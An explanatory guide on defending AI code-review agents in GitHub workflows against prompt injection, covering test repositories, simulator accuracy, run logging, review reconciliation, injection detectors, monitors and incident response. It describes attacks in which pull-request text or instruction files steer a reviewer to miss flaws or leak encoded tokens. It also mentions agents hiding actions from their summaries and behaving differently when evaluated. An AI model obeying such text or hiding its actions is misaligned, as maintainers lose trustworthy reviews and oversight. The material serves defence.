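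On 28 October 2026, GitHub also released a preview of an AI scanner that searches a whole repository for vulnerabilities. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026), the scanner covers languages that CodeQL doesn't support and finds problems that fixed rules can miss. Its findings appear in the same list as CodeQL's.

According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026), the version for pull requests produces advisory findings that can't block a merge, and it doesn't run on pull requests from forks. It would therefore skip the volunteer's change to the leap-year library, and the whole-repository scan would normally reach her code only after a maintainer had merged it.

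According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, the scanner uses its own prompts and ignores instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, so a contributor can't redirect it with the kind of file that worked in GitInject. A separate feature, AI applications scanning, looks for indirect prompt injection risks in AI applications and agents. Turning on one doesn't turn on the other, so an auditor who hears that a project "has AI Scan" should ask which feature is enabled.

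A scanner can report that a stranger's text reaches an agent with a powerful token, but it can't determine whether the model would follow instructions in that text or whether GitHub would start the job for a stranger.

### Building a copy with nothing to steal

The library's maintainers can copy the code, workflows and instruction files into a new repository under a separate account, so that a token leaked during a test can't give access to the real project. The test repository should use the same versions of the model and the action as the real pipeline.

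The copy needs new credentials. The model key has to work for the agent to run, but it can have a spending limit of a few dollars. Every other secret can be an invented value. If one of these invented values appears in a comment, log or commit, a real secret could have leaked the same way. The maintainers should also search for encoded forms, because Guan's attack on Copilot got past a scanner that recognised tokens only in their usual format.

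The copy shouldn't share a cache, a package-publishing account or an MCP connection with the real project. If the agent normally reads from an outside service, a small stand-in program can return saved responses.

The maintainers need at least two test accounts, one with write access and one that can only submit from a fork. Testing with only one of them can give misleading results. GitInject's log attack, for example, worked only for the owner. The maintainers can run the tests in a public copy of the repository and delete it afterward. A private copy can't show how the public project handles submissions from strangers, because GitHub has separate fork settings for private repositories.

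Maintainers can test the job's permissions without the model by replacing the agent with a short script that attempts actions the job shouldn't allow, such as pushing to the default branch. One attempt at each action is enough, because permissions don't vary from run to run as a model's answers do.

### How three simulators compared with live runs

Running a real workflow is slow, so researchers often use simulators, which give the model imitation tools and record what it tries to do. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with live runs on GitHub. They used 69 attack channels, meaning routes by which an attack might succeed, and 14 of them worked in the live runs.

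| Simulator | Working attacks it detected | Working attacks it missed | Failed attacks it predicted would work | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

AgentDojo missed ten attacks, a false-negative rate of 71.4%, because its imitation shell had no real machine behind it. In one case, the model followed the injected text and looked for a credential that GitHub's checkout step leaves on a real runner. The imitation shell returned nothing, so AgentDojo scored the attack as a failure, although the same action exposed a working token on GitHub.

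The eight false positives (14.5%) were attacks that AgentDojo predicted would succeed but GitHub's set-up would have stopped. These errors occurred because AgentDojo doesn't reproduce a real runner's sandbox, which can hide environment variables from the agent, or its network rules, which can block outgoing connections.

InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live runs more often than AgentDojo did, but they detected none of the working attacks. Because attacks failed in 55 of the 69 channels, a program that always answered "safe" would also agree in 55 of 69 cases, or 79.7%. AgentDojo agreed less often because some of the successes it predicted did not occur, although four did. The number of working attacks a test tool catches is therefore a better first criterion for choosing one than its overall accuracy.

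These rates depend on which channels the researchers chose. They deliberately included attacks that exploit the state of a live runner and attacks that the sandbox blocks, which are the cases where a simulator is most likely to be wrong. Isbarov and colleagues also point out that these simulators weren't designed for this setting, and that adding the runner's state to one would narrow the gap. A simulator is still an easy way to find out whether a model tends to follow injected text, but it can't show that a pipeline is safe.

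### What to run in the copy

| Test | What the maintainers submit | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normal review | A sound change from each account | The agent covers every changed file and raises no serious objection |
| Test pull request | A harmless change with a known defect | The agent reports that defect in the right place |
| Published attack case | An existing case, unaltered, alongside a known defect | No invented secret leaks, no unwanted action occurs, and the agent still reports the defect |
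| Incomplete response | A saved refusal, empty reply, cut-off answer or error in place of the model's answer | The gate withholds its pass and asks a maintainer to review |

The normal reviews come first because they show whether the safeguards have broken the service. In GitInject, most defences broke at least one of the five legitimate tasks.

The maintainers can reintroduce bugs they have already fixed, such as the leap-year error, in the test pull requests, because they know exactly where each one is and why it matters. It helps to put the same defect in both a short change and a very long one, since Cloudflare's models missed far more in large files.

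Maintainers can test with published attack cases instead of writing injected text themselves. Isbarov and colleagues released their framework with all eleven attack scenarios after telling the affected providers. Failing one of these cases is clear evidence of a problem, but passing is weaker evidence of safety because the providers have seen the cases and may have changed their products in response.

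Each attack case also needs a run without the injected text. If the agent misses the defect in both runs, the miss in the attack run can't be attributed to the injected text. Including a defect also lets testers detect a model that resists the injected text by giving no review.

The maintainers should score leaks and unwanted actions by inspecting the repository, the logs and the tool calls. The agent's own account is unreliable because a successful attack can change it. A person has to read the reviews to score changed verdicts.

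Anthropic's old refusal test string no longer works, so the maintainers need another way to produce incomplete responses. A stand-in for the model can return a saved reply with the right status code and stop reason. Ordinary code handles that reply the same way each time, so one test for each kind of reply is usually enough.

### How many clean runs are enough

When the model itself is under test, one run shows very little. The wide ranges that Isbarov and colleagues give for their five-run cases come from the Wilson method. If an attack never succeeds in *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is

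z² ÷ (n + z²)

where z is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence, so z² is about 3.84. For five runs this gives 3.84 ÷ 8.84, or 43.4%.

| Runs with no success | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43.4% |
| 20 | 16.1% |
| 73 | Just under 5% |
| 381 | Just under 1% |

Five runs can easily miss an attack that sometimes works. In GitInject's test on Hugging Face, injected text in a pull request's description changed the verdict in one of five runs. If the true success rate was 20%, a team that ran the same test would see no successful attacks about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

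The same arithmetic applies to missed defects. A reviewer that finds the leap-year error in all five runs could still miss it 43.4% of the time.

Getting below 5% for a single case can be expensive. Anthropic says its hosted reviews cost $15 to $25 on average, so 73 runs would cost $1,095 to $1,825. The result would apply only to that case, model and workflow. The interval accounts for chance variation between runs, but not for a rewording, a different text field or an unpublished attack.

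Running 73 different cases once each would test a wider range of injections, and if every injection failed, that would put the average success rate across those cases below 5%. But an injection that works half the time could still fail on its only run. A small project should probably run many cases a few times each, then repeat the ones where a success would do the most harm. If the worst outcome is a stolen publishing token, removing the token takes less work than 381 clean runs and gives much stronger assurance.

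### Testing the tasks the agent will actually do

An agent's exposure also depends on its task. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment on 20 real repositories to which the researchers had added malicious code in one of two ways. They gave a coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, one of four tasks, worded in one of four ways, under one of three sets of project rules. Testing every combination took 1,920 runs. An attack counted as successful if a local test server received a secret that the researchers had planted.

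| Task | Attacks that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1% to 50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2% to 28.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 11.9% to 18.2% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 6.4% to 11.5% |

Attacks succeeded about five times as often when the agent ran the tests as when it fixed a bug. The agent also warned the user less often when running tests than when installing the project. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent treats test files as part of the project's infrastructure and reads more selectively when fixing a bug. A simpler reason is that the malicious code was in the test files, so an agent that runs them as requested runs that code, whether or not it would follow injected text. If the library's repair agent runs a volunteer's tests, it needs a sandbox whichever model it uses.

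The wording of the request mattered much less. Very short, indirect requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29%, but the interval runs from 2% to 49%. The researchers had also chosen their three unusual styles because these stood out in a trial on part of the same benchmark, which makes a borderline result less convincing. They offer two incompatible explanations for the reduction, that the agent stops before it reaches the malicious code and that it explores more thoroughly and notices the code. This evidence does not justify writing vague prompts as a defence.

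One set of project rules included security directives, such as a ban on running unverified code. With these rules the agent raised more alerts, but attacks didn't clearly become less successful, often because the alert came after the code had run. A test that counts an alert as a pass would therefore overstate the protection, so the maintainers should record whether the alert came before or after the harmful action.

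Zhu and colleagues ran each combination once, choosing variety over repetition. They repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.5, with the agent OpenCode, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Success rates varied considerably between set-ups, but running tests was the riskiest task in all of them. The library's maintainers should therefore test each task their agents perform, using the exact wording and rules in the workflow, since a clean result for the review agent doesn't show that the repair agent is safe.

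### Attackers who can try again

Fixed test cases also don't adapt when they fail, as a human attacker would. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people could revise their attacks. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. There were 41 scenarios, including 15 for coding agents, and some imitated the review of a GitHub pull request.

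In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Of all attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. Participants could see the conversation before the injected text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would rarely know. But the percentages include failed attempts by beginners, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. A skilled attacker might therefore do better than the average even with less information.

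Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants didn't seem to be running out of attacks. Even at a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

Newer models are more resistant. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 in a test by Gray Swan, the company behind the competition. These figures aren't directly comparable with the competition's, which are per attempt.

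The competition also shows how a published test set can make a pipeline look safer than it is. The organisers released their test environment and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model, selecting only attacks that hadn't worked on any of the closed models. A project that uses Claude could run all 95, see none succeed, and learn almost nothing about its own exposure.

A similar gap appeared with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in this mode across 72 scenarios, but the security researcher Johann Rehberger reached a success rate of up to 80% in a small test aimed specifically at it (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Willison later accepted a reader's correction that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions,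 and renamed it a "confused environment attack".

Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Rehberger ran each variant five times, with three or four successes in each. Four successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from 38% to 96%. Even the low end is far from zero, but Rehberger's test and Anthropic's scenarios measure different things, and Anthropic's used a browser rather than a code-review workflow, so a maintainer can't take either figure as the rate for her own pipeline.

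### Running the tests again after a change

A test result applies to the versions tested. The library's maintainers should repeat the tests after changing the model, the action, the trigger, the permissions, the prompt or an instruction file. Providers also make changes of their own. Isbarov and colleagues warn that any vulnerability they found may already have been patched, and that each new kind of configuration file may introduce another. Pinning the model and action to exact versions makes it easier to tell when to retest.

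A change that helps a classifier catch more attacks can also make it miss some it used to catch. Anthropic strengthened its auto-mode classifier after the safety organisation Apollo Research found attacks that got past it. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A team that retested only the old version's failures would not have found these new ones.

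If the maintainers adjust their prompt until every test passes, they may have fitted it to those tests. Following the example of Apollo's unseen attacks, they can set aside a few published cases and known defects and use them only to check a finished change.

The maintainers should also expect some results to change by chance. A reviewer that finds a certain defect 90% of the time will miss it at least twice in five runs about 8% of the time. With ten such test pull requests, the chance that at least one is missed two or more times is about 57%, even if nothing has changed. More runs of the affected case will usually show whether the detection rate has really dropped, and the maintainers can keep the old version in service until they know.

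The maintainers don't need to run every test after every change. After a change to the trigger or permissions, they can begin with two quick tests, the script that attempts forbidden actions and a submission from the outside account. After switching to a new model, they should run the whole set, including the tests with incomplete responses, because the provider may report a refusal or a cut-off answer differently. For each round they should record the date, the versions, the number of runs and every failure, so that the next person to change the workflow can compare results. They can't learn from the copy what strangers will send to the real project, so they have to continue some checks after deployment.

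## Monitoring runs for steering and silent failure

In a test copy, the maintainers know what each review should say because they planted the defects. They don't know this in the real pipeline, but they can still find out whether a review took place, what the agent read and what it did, if each run leaves a record and somebody compares that record with the repository.

### What each run should record

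| Field | What to save | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What triggered the run, and when | Runs that nobody expected, or an event with no run after it |
| Author | Who wrote the text, and separately who started the run | A stranger's text in a run that a trusted person started |
| Commit reviewed | The ID of the commit the agent read | A review that is older than the latest code |
| Instruction files loaded | Each file's location, branch and version | Instructions that came from the contribution under review |
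| Sources read | Every description, comment, file and outside response | Where injected text came from, and which changed files the agent never opened |
| Tool calls | The tool, the details passed to it, and whether the call went ahead | Actions that nobody requested, including blocked attempts |
| Stop reason | Why the model stopped writing | Refusals and cut-off answers |
| Token use | Tokens read and written | Endless retries, or a very short reading of a very long change |
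| Verdict | The findings, in a fixed form | A finding that disappeared before posting |
| Posted output | The ID and text of each comment, label or approval | A finished review that never reached the pull request |

The program that runs the agent should write the record of each run, because injected text can change the agent's own account of its work. The program should write the opening entry before the model starts. If it writes only at the end, a run that crashes leaves no record, and the pull request looks like one that never needed a review.

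The author field needs two names because the account that performs an action may not belong to the person who instigated it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an attacker who misuses a purchasing agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because the agent acts under its own trusted identity. A review pipeline has the same weakness. Its log would show the project's bot posting a comment as usual, and only the list of sources would show whose text the bot had just read.

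Some attacks are visible in only one logged field. When Isbarov and colleagues used a contributor's CLAUDE.md to make Claude overlook a flawed security check, the run finished as usual and posted an ordinary review. The stop reason, token use and tool calls could all have looked normal. A list of instruction files would have shown that one came from the pull request.

### Current official guidance

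Official guidance covers agents in general and contains little about code review, so maintainers have to adapt it. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to log which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and to use several independent monitors that compare the agent's reports with system logs. They also warn that agent logs grow very large and repetitive, which makes them hard to search.

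The US cybersecurity agency CISA released a Logging Reference Architecture for federal agencies in August 2026. Zorz (2026) points out in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* that private teams can use its checklists too. CISA warns that a connected log can still be useless if the data arrives late, lacks important details, has unreliable timestamps or survives only as a summary. One of its checks is whether the team would notice if logging degraded.

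The federal baseline is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Cline's case suggests that keeping them for a few weeks isn't enough. The vulnerable workflow went live 58 days before the unauthorised release, so a team that kept logs for 30 days would have lost the first four weeks by the time it had a reason to look.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including securing the monitors and retaining evidence. The practices are meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. The document defines a "control incident" as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. Actions caused by prompt injection therefore fall outside the definition, and a project that adopts these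 categories should handle them as ordinary security incidents.

NIST plans to publish more specific guidance. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) lists a volume of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, in a series that NIST expects to finish in 2027.

A team can base the record's format on OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports its activity. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's version, errors, token use and the reason the model stopped. It also has separate fields for the requested model and the one that answered, which would expose an unplanned switch to a weaker model. But the stop reason is only "recommended", so a tool can follow the conventions and still omit the field that reveals a refusal. A review pipeline also needs its own fields for instruction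 files and findings.

The April 2026 version of these conventions had "Development" status, which means the names could change. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* says the conventions have since moved to a separate repository, so a team should check there before building on them.

### Keeping secrets out of the record

A complete record contains everything the agent read, including any secret a tool returned. Anyone who can open the record can steal the secret. Other GitHub users can read the workflow logs on a public repository, so the detailed record has to be stored elsewhere.

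The library's maintainers can split the record of each run in two. A short entry, visible to anyone who watches the pipeline, holds IDs, counts, file versions and the verdict. It links to the raw prompts and tool output, which are kept in a separate store that only one or two people can open. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, suggests a similar arrangement for inputs and outputs that are too large for the main record. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the content of prompts and messages unless an operator turns it on. Leaving that content out permanently would be a mistake here, because an attacker can edit or delete the original text, and the saved copy may be the only evidence.

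The program should remove secrets before it saves anything, since cleaning up later leaves a period when they are readable. GitHub already masks known secrets in workflow logs, but Nakibly and Babo found an attack on Google's Gemini CLI repository in which the hidden text had the agent encode the repository token, and the masking doesn't detect the encoded form. A filter can search for common encodings of each secret but not every possible one, so keeping secrets out of the run is more reliable.

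The agent must also be unable to change the record. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a malicious insider who asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the logs. They recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it. For the library, this means sending entries to a separate account with a credential that can add entries but not alter or remove them. The agent shouldn't have access to that credential, or it could add false entries.

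### Checking that every pull request got a review

The most important check is that **every eligible pull request has a completed review of its latest commit**. A short script can test this using the record and GitHub's data, without judging anyone's text.

"Eligible" needs a written definition, which might exclude drafts. The script should apply the definition again when somebody tries to merge, because a contributor could open a change as a draft, avoid the review, and mark it ready later.

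Suppose a project much larger than the leap-year library has 200 eligible pull requests in one day. The figures and causes below are invented.

| Stage | Pull requests remaining | Lost at this stage | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, according to GitHub | 200 | | |
| Event recorded | 196 | 4 | The commit message contained GitHub's instruction to skip workflows |
| Run started | 190 | 6 | A condition skipped the review job |
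| Run completed | 181 | 9 | Four refusals, three provider errors, two runs out of turns |
| Review posted | 178 | 3 | The posting step failed and the findings stayed in the log |
| Review covers the latest commit | 171 | 7 | The contributor pushed more code afterward |

Twenty-nine pull requests, or 14.5% of the total, have no current review. A dashboard that divides completed runs by started runs would show 181 out of 190, or 95%, which looks healthy. An alarm based on failed requests to the model would count only the three provider errors.

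The list of pull requests has to come from GitHub because four of the missing reviews left no trace in the pipeline's records. A script that started from those records would miss them.

The script also has to match each review to its pull request and commit, since totals can agree by accident. If the agent reviews one change twice and another not at all, 200 pull requests still produce 200 reviews.

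Once the script has found the 29 unreviewed pull requests, the maintainers can start with any that have already been merged, because that code is now in the project. They can then look for patterns in the rest. For example, six skipped reviews on pull requests from six outside contributors would suggest a badly written condition. Four refusals on changes to the same security file would be a reason to read the raw text.

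Most projects could run this check hourly, with enough delay that reviews still in progress don't count as missing. The check is useful even for a project that already has a gate to block unreviewed merges. A gate handles one pull request at a time and can be misconfigured or skipped, and an hourly count would show that changes were getting through without reviews.

The script can fail silently too. It should therefore send a report even when nothing is missing, so that the maintainers notice if the reports stop.

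### Test pull requests

Reconciliation shows that a review exists, but the review may still be bad. To check whether the working pipeline still finds a known defect, the maintainers can regularly submit a test pull request containing that defect through the same route as a real contribution and compare the review with the expected finding.

Suppose a general fault, such as a changed model or a badly edited instruction file, suppresses the known finding in 20% of reviews. One test has an 80% chance of looking normal. If the tests are independent, the chance that 14 of them all miss the fault is

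0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4%

One test a day would therefore give about a 96% chance of noticing within two weeks. Rarer faults take far more tests.

| Share of reviews in which the fault suppresses the finding | Tests needed for at least a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Fourteen tests sent within the same minute may not be independent, because they might all arrive during one brief outage or all miss it. The maintainers should therefore spread them out.

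The calculation also assumes that a healthy reviewer always finds the defect. If a healthy reviewer finds it only 90% of the time, the chance of at least one miss in 14 tests is 77%. The best test defects are the ones the agent found on every run in the copy. After a miss, the maintainers can repeat the test a few times before concluding that the reviewer has got worse.

A test pull request should look like ordinary work. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so a title such as "reviewer test" could spoil the result. The maintainers also need to vary the defects, because an agent that can search old pull requests might find the answer to an earlier test. They should use a rule outside the agent to block the test pull request from merging, then close it.

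Test pull requests can't detect injected text that is confined to somebody else's pull request, because each review starts with its own prompt. If an attacker hides an instruction in the description of one change, the agent reads it only while reviewing that change. The agent reviews the test pull request properly because it doesn't contain the instruction. In the formula, the chance that the attack affects a test is zero rather than 20%, so the chance that all 14 tests look normal is (1 − 0)¹⁴, or 1. Running more tests doesn't change this.

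Tests can reveal injected text only if it has reached something that reviews share, such as an instruction file on the trusted branch, a stored conversation or the budget. To check one suspicious pull request, a maintainer can copy it, text included, into the test repository and add a known defect. Finding that defect in the review proves little if the attacker's text concerns a different kind of flaw. The instruction file in GitInject steered Claude away from comparisons in security code, but Claude might well have reported a date error added to the same change.

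### Why most injection alerts are false

Tests can't find injected text in other people's pull requests. Scanning every pull request might, but it can be very inaccurate. Of 123 keyword matches that Nakibly and Babo checked in the GitHub census, 116 were false. Fifty-three were ordinary English, 29 were vulnerability reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software that detects or removes injected text. A project that takes security seriously will attract more of these reports, discussions and tests than most.

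Language models were also usually wrong when they labelled something an attack. Manual review confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that the stronger of the census's two models labelled as attacks. Another 101 were notes that projects had left for their own agents, worded like an attacker's commands.

The label also missed 11 attacks that manual review found among items the stronger model had classed as harmless steering of an agent's writing. It therefore covered 32 of the 43 confirmed attacks, or 74%. The true share is probably lower, because nobody read the millions of items that the models had discarded.

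These detectors weren't careless. The 987 wrong attack labels came from a search of 142.7 million items, which is about seven false alarms per million. They still outnumbered the correct labels by 31 to 1, because attacks were so rare. The same thing happens to any detector that looks for something rare. If *p* is the share of items that are attacks, *r* the share of attacks the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless items it flags, the chance that an alert is real is

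*rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The census found an average of one attack per 3.3 million items. At that rate, a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless items would raise about 3,300 false alarms per attack on average, and about 0.03% of its alerts would be real.

In a repository that is attacked more often, a larger share of the detector's alerts would be real. Gemini CLI's repository received about one hidden attack per 2,400 items between March and August 2026. The same detector would raise about 2.4 false alarms per attack there, so 29% of its alerts would be real. The actual share is probably lower, because people who report bugs in an AI tool often quote prompts, which can trigger false alarms.

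The ratio matters less than the work each alert creates. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a project with 200 pull requests a day would get a false alarm about every five days, and the leap-year library, with 500 issues and pull requests a year, would get one every two years. Somebody at either project could read the raw text each time, but an alert should not automatically ban a contributor or replace every secret.

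### Comparing text, action and outcome checks

| Check | What it examines | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | Text on its way to the agent | Recognisable injected text, before the agent acts | New wording, encoded text, and instructions that resemble ordinary project rules |
| Action alert | Tool calls, network connections and use of credentials | Unrequested commands, attempts to read secrets, calls that a permission check blocked | False verdicts and refusals, which need no unusual action |
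| Outcome check | The repository and its reviews afterward | Missing reviews, unexpected labels or releases, known defects that went unreported | Defects that nobody knew about, and any harm done before the check |

A text detector acts early, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until it passes. One attacker in the census filed the same request twice against one project, disguising the characters the second time.

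Alerts based on an agent's actions don't depend on how the injected text is worded. They suit a review agent well because it only has to read the project's files and post comments, so opening a file outside the checkout or contacting an unfamiliar server is worth an alert. The same rule would produce constant false alarms on a maintainer's laptop, where an agent does many kinds of work. It also helps to compare the agent's summary with its tool calls, since an action missing from the summary may mean that somebody told the agent not to report it.

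The maintainers can make action alerts more precise by leaving a decoy key on the runner. No legitimate job uses the key, and its issuer reports any attempt to use it. A report would be strong evidence that something had read the runner's secrets, but it wouldn't show whether injected text or an ordinary malicious program was responsible.

To measure outcomes, Isbarov and colleagues checked the repository's state through GitHub's interface wherever they could, because a successful injection can't corrupt that check. An ordinary script can confirm that a label changed or a token appeared in a comment, but it can't detect that a sentence is missing from a review.

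A false verdict on a real contribution is the hardest outcome to detect because it involves no unusual action, the injected text may look like a normal project rule, and nobody knows in advance what the review should have found. The easiest defence is to alert on the conditions that make it possible, such as a changed instruction file or hidden text from an outsider, and have a person review those changes.

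### When the monitor reads the same text

A second model that checks reviews for missing findings can be misled by the same injected text if it reads the whole pull request. Suppose each model misses a certain flaw in 10% of reviews. If their misses are independent, both will miss it in only 1% of reviews. If the same text misleads both, the figure could be close to 10%. The second model would then catch almost nothing the first missed, and its agreement would give false reassurance.

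Using a different company's model as the monitor may help, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will resist an attack that steers the reviewer. In GitInject, the same kinds of instruction file worked on models from three companies. A monitoring model can also refuse to answer, as Claude Opus 5.5 did for about half of the replayed census attacks, so the pipeline has to treat a missing answer as a failed check.

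The census shows how much the task matters. Nakibly and Babo used GPT-5.6 Luna as their fast screening model, and it flagged all 43 attacks they later confirmed. When they replayed those attacks with Luna acting as the project's agent, it followed eight. As a screener, Luna had no tools, received the text between markers as data, and only had to classify it, which probably explains much of the difference.

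This doesn't show that Luna is a reliable detector. An attack that Luna missed during screening would never have reached the later stages, so it couldn't be among the 43. Any project that tests a model on the attacks that same model found will also leave out the ones it missed.

The monitor should therefore receive different input than the reviewer did. It could get the changed code and the trusted instruction files, but not the contributor's description or instruction files. If it finds a serious flaw that the reviewer omitted, a maintainer can compare the two reviews. Code comments would still reach the monitor. They could be removed too, but Thornton found that weaker models caught fewer vulnerabilities without them. A different monitor could read only the tool calls, although these can also carry an attacker's words in a file name or a search term.

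A monitor's approval shouldn't cancel an alert from another check. Zorz reports that CISA's architecture treats AI tools' output as derived data, keeps it linked to the original record, and leaves decisions with serious consequences to human review. In a review pipeline, the monitor can flag a run for a person, who should then read the original text and tool calls instead of the monitor's summary.

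### Responding to an alert

The response should match the strength of the evidence. If a text detector raises an alert, a maintainer can hold that one pull request and read its raw text. If the agent ran an unrequested command or somebody used the decoy key, she should assume that an attacker has controlled a run and take the steps below.

She first stops automatic merging and any automatic publishing that depends on it. She then cancels the agent's current runs and switches off its triggers, since another copy of the text may be in the queue. Any maintainer should have permission to do this without a meeting. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills, and a short one would show whether the switch works and whether everyone knows where it is.

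Next she saves the run's log, the prompt, the tool output, the raw text of the pull request, and the versions of the model and action somewhere the agent can't reach. She does this before any clean-up because deleting the pull request could destroy the only copy of the attack. She shouldn't ask her usual coding agent to investigate, since it would read the injected text with all her permissions. She also shouldn't paste the text into a public issue, where the triage agent would read it.

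Then she replaces every secret the run could have reached, including any token it could have requested. Short-lived credentials reduce this work, and ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend ones that expire when the job ends. But a thief may have used a short-lived token before it expired, so she also has to check for new releases, moved tags, changed workflows and altered caches. She should confirm that each long-lived key she replaced no longer works, a test that would have shown Cline's staff that they had deleted the wrong token.

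After that she removes the text from everything an agent might read again. Closing the original issue or pull request doesn't remove its text, and copies may remain in stored conversations, the agent's saved notes, caches, summaries and files the agent wrote during the run. Deleting a stored conversation and starting a new one is usually easier than finding every copy inside it.

Finally, she uses the record to identify the affected changes and has them reviewed again, including any the project has already merged. If the injected text was in one description, perhaps only one review is suspect. If it was in an instruction file on the trusted branch for three days, she needs to redo every review that loaded that version of the file. The new reviews should start with clean context, and a person should read the changes that affect security or publishing.

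NIST, NSA and CISA advise verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. For the library, that means repeating the attack in the test copy with the fix in place, then sending a test pull request through the real pipeline. Automatic merging can stay off until both tests give the right result and the second round of reviews is complete.
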